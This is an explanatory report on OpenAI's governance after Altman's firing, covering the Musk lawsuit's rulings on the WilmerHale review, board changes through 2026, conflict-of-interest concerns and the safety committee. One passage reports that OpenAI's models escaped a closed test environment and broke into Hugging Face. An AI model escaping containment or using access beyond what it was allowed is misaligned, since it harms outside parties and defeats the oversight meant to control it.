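Musk's lawsuit brought out some evidence that OpenAI had kept private. In July 2025 Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge handling pretrial evidence, ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the firing. Eslinger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* that Hixson considered the documents relevant to Musk's fraud and charitable trust claims. Hixson also granted Musk's request for material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

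Such an order can cover ordinary business records, like emails between directors, even if a law firm has already reviewed them. But relevant documents can still be privileged, so OpenAI could object to handing over confidential communications with its lawyers. Musk could therefore obtain much of the evidence WilmerHale reviewed without learning the firm's analysis of it.

On February 24, 2026, Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep the review from the jury. His lawyers expected OpenAI to present a one-sided summary of the conclusions while limiting their ability to question the review's scope or independence, PYMNTS reported. They also feared that jurors would defer to a prominent law firm instead of weighing the facts themselves. Musk also argued that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively, and that the findings were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof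 that they are true.

On March 25, Gonzalez Rogers gave Musk most of what he wanted in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but barred defense witnesses from testifying that "a prominent law firm conducted an independent investigation upon which OpenAI relied". She also saw no basis for admitting the five exhibits attached to Musk's motion, which included the board's resolutions, the press release announcing the results, and a social media post by Murati. *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) described the ruling as excluding evidence on the investigation, which is right except that witnesses could still say OpenAI had consulted lawyers.

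She thought it "neither surprising nor controversial" that an organization would rely on legal advice, so a general statement that OpenAI had done so could do little harm. But if OpenAI described the scope or nature of the investigation, the court would need "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". Musk's lawyers would have wanted to ask who picked the overseers, which questions WilmerHale pursued, and what the summary left out. OpenAI would then have had to answer or claim privilege, and the jury would have spent time on a dispute it did not have to decide.

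Gonzalez Rogers's ruling is not evidence that WilmerHale did poor work, because she did not decide whether the review was thorough or independent. She also did not decide whether OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. She gave the same "mini-trial" reason for limiting evidence about OpenAI's negotiations with two state attorneys general, the articles of incorporation of Musk's company xAI, and an expert witness's family litigation.

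In the same order, she allowed Toner's testimony about her Economist article because Toner had co-written it. The jury could therefore hear one of the directors who fired Altman explain her criticisms, but not OpenAI's account of what its lawyers had concluded about them.

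## Who joined the board afterwards, and what changed in its rules?

On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced that the WilmerHale review had ended and that its board was expanding. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo became directors, and Altman regained the board seat he had given up in November. Brockman remained an executive but did not rejoin the board.

### Seven directors and no safety researcher

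All three new directors had helped run large organizations. OpenAI introduced Desmond-Hellmann as the former chief executive of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, a director of Pfizer, and a member of the council that advises the US president on science and technology. Seligman had been Sony's top lawyer and president of Sony Entertainment, and sat on three corporate boards, including Paramount Global's. Simo ran the grocery delivery company Instacart and was a director of Shopify, which makes software for online stores.

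With Altman, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, they made a board of seven. It now had people who knew how to manage a big charity, deal with regulators and run a consumer business, and most of them had far more boardroom experience than the directors who had fired Altman. But nobody on it was an AI researcher or had made a career of AI safety, whereas the prior Board had included Sutskever and Toner. When Zico Kolter joined five months later, OpenAI presented the appointment as adding expertise in AI safety and alignment, which suggests it saw the gap too.

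Altman's return to the board undid one of the few concessions the departing directors had won, though chief executives often sit on their own boards. A majority was four votes, as it had been in November, but D'Angelo was now the only director left who had voted to remove him.

### The rules announced the same day

OpenAI also announced four changes to its governance: new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline, and additional board committees. It described each in about a line. OpenAI did not attribute any of the changes to WilmerHale, and the published summary contains no recommendations about governance, though the changes may have been responses to problems the firm had found.

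A company's governance guidelines typically cover how the board meets, what information directors receive, and how they evaluate the chief executive. Good guidelines might have addressed the complaint that directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. OpenAI did not quote or describe its new guidelines when it announced them. The guidelines gained some legal weight in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers critical of the restructuring, explains that the resulting agreements require OpenAI to maintain guidelines and conflict policies. The for-profit company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend its guidelines.

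The conflict-of-interest policy is just as hard to assess, because OpenAI said it had strengthened the policy but not how. The new board also set up an audit committee to review possible conflicts, but the details never became public, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). In September 2026, Not For Private Gain still found no disclosure of what the policy says.

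Like Altman, Taylor was a director with outside interests. He had his own AI startup, Sierra, and a few weeks before the March announcement he promised to recuse himself from OpenAI decisions that might overlap with it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself* (2024).

The hotline lets employees and contractors report concerns anonymously. It addressed a real problem, since even Sutskever had hidden his complaints from Altman. In its announcement, OpenAI did not say who would read the reports or whether a complaint about the chief executive would go directly to the board.

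OpenAI named only one of the new committees, Mission & Strategy, which was to focus on carrying out the company's core mission, and did not list the members. The 2025 agreements require the for-profit's board to have three more committees, of only independent directors, for audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that these committees exist, or of who sits on them.

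### From seven directors to eleven

Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the board in June 2024. He had led US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency until that February, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August. His research includes testing how robust AI models are, so his appointment gave the board a member who worked on safety as a technical subject. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who invests in infrastructure such as airports and energy, joined in January 2025.

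In August 2025 Simo became head of OpenAI's applications business, so she was no longer an outside overseer of management. She no longer appears on the company's list of directors. She went on medical leave in April 2026 and became a part-time adviser that July because a chronic illness had worsened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*).

On October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has to consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation holds 26% of the Group's equity but can appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time. Most directors sit on both boards. Kolter was the first exception, as he votes only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's as an observer.

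Summers left three weeks later. Lawmakers had released his correspondence with the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and on Monday, November 17, 2025, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" of having stayed in touch with Epstein and would step back from public commitments. He resigned from OpenAI's board that Wednesday, saying this was in line with Monday's announcement. OpenAI said it respected his choice and thanked him for his contributions (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). Nothing in that report connects his departure to the review he had overseen.

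In July 2026 two bankers joined both boards: David Vélez, the founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial services company BNY. The OpenAI Foundation emphasized their philanthropy and experience running global institutions. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) interpreted the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. Not For Private Gain pointed out that Nubank and BNY are also customers that OpenAI profiles on its website, which might create conflicts of interest for the two men.

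The newest director is Paul Christiano, whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced on September 9, 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from anything concerning OpenAI. Like Kolter, he votes only on the Foundation's board. The 2025 agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second such director, and his appointment appears to meet that requirement a few weeks before the deadline.

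As of December 2026, the Foundation's board seems to have eleven members: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Nakasone, Kolter, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince and Christiano. Only Altman and D'Angelo remain from the prior Board. Taylor still chairs both boards and is the only member of the Special Committee who remains. He may also be the only current director who heard the findings directly from WilmerHale, since it is disputed who else received the firm's briefings.

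### A safety committee with Altman on it, then without him

On May 28, 2024, the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions across OpenAI. Taylor chaired it, the other first members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, and they had 90 days to produce their first recommendations, according to OpenAI (2024). Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior safety researcher, had left the company that month. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) noted that, after such criticism, people might question Altman's place on the committee.

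The obvious objection is that the committee was supposed to check management's safety decisions, but Altman, the head of management, was one of its four members. Toner's podcast interview came out the same day. Nakasone and Kolter joined the committee that summer, while Altman was still on it. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Kolter, without Altman or Taylor, and with the power to delay a model's release.

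The committee appears to have used this power. Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays happened.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any staff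 of their own.

This is close to the problem the prior Board complained about. Even independent directors can hardly delay a dangerous test or release they don't know about. Removing Altman from the committee dealt with an obvious conflict of interest, but its members still depend on OpenAI's employees to tell them what is going on.

Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second technical expert. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that the other committee members took the problem seriously, but he thought the world should judge OpenAI by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

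### Altman's investments

Some of the directors who fired Altman had worried that they knew too little about his investments to tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI but has stakes in hundreds of startups, some of which do business with it. Musk's lawyers brought up several at the trial, including the payments company Stripe and the chip maker Cerebras, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

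The best-documented case is Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman owned about a third of it, a stake worth around $1.6 billion, according to figures put to him at trial and reported by SiliconANGLE. He proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. At that valuation, a third of the company would be worth over $11 billion, before counting the new investors' shares.

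Altman recused himself from the formal decision, as a conflict policy should require, and OpenAI declined to invest. Business Today also reported that some employees avoided an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court. OpenAI signed a separate agreement for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, which Helion then cited to prospective investors. A recusal rule that covers only the final vote would still let an executive propose a deal that could make him billions. Without the text of OpenAI's policy, outsiders can't tell whether it covers more than the vote.

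On May 8, 2026, James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Altman for a briefing on the audit committee and for OpenAI's past and present conflict-of-interest policies. The same House committee had released Summers's emails. Comer's letter (House Oversight Committee, 2026) set a deadline of May 22 and cited the Helion proposal. Six Republican state attorneys general also urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

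*Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to Wieder's questions about Comer's letter. Taylor had defended Altman in April, calling him "uniquely qualified" to lead the company. His defense answers doubts about Altman's ability but has little bearing on whether the conflict rules work.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

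The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

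They replied on October 8 with a joint letter denying that they had leaked concerns about a new model to The Information or done anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They also warned that abrupt dismissals like theirs were making colleagues afraid to speak up. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they described different reasons for their firings. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said she was told it was for accessing an executive's email, using access the company had granted her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked.

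OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Karl Koch and two other advocates for AI whistleblowers argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that OpenAI had promised to share information with outside evaluators and then punished employees for doing so. Their criticism is fair if Korbak's account is right, but it fits Wang's case much less well.

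The dispute tests the whistleblower hotline only indirectly, because OpenAI says it fired the three over how they handled information, and none of their accounts depends on an anonymous report. Employees can use the hotline anonymously, but someone whose job is to answer an outside evaluator's questions doesn't have that protection and needs to know in advance what the company allows. OpenAI has not published the specific violations it found, perhaps partly to protect the privacy of the people involved, so its other safety staff can't learn from its public statements what the three did wrong.
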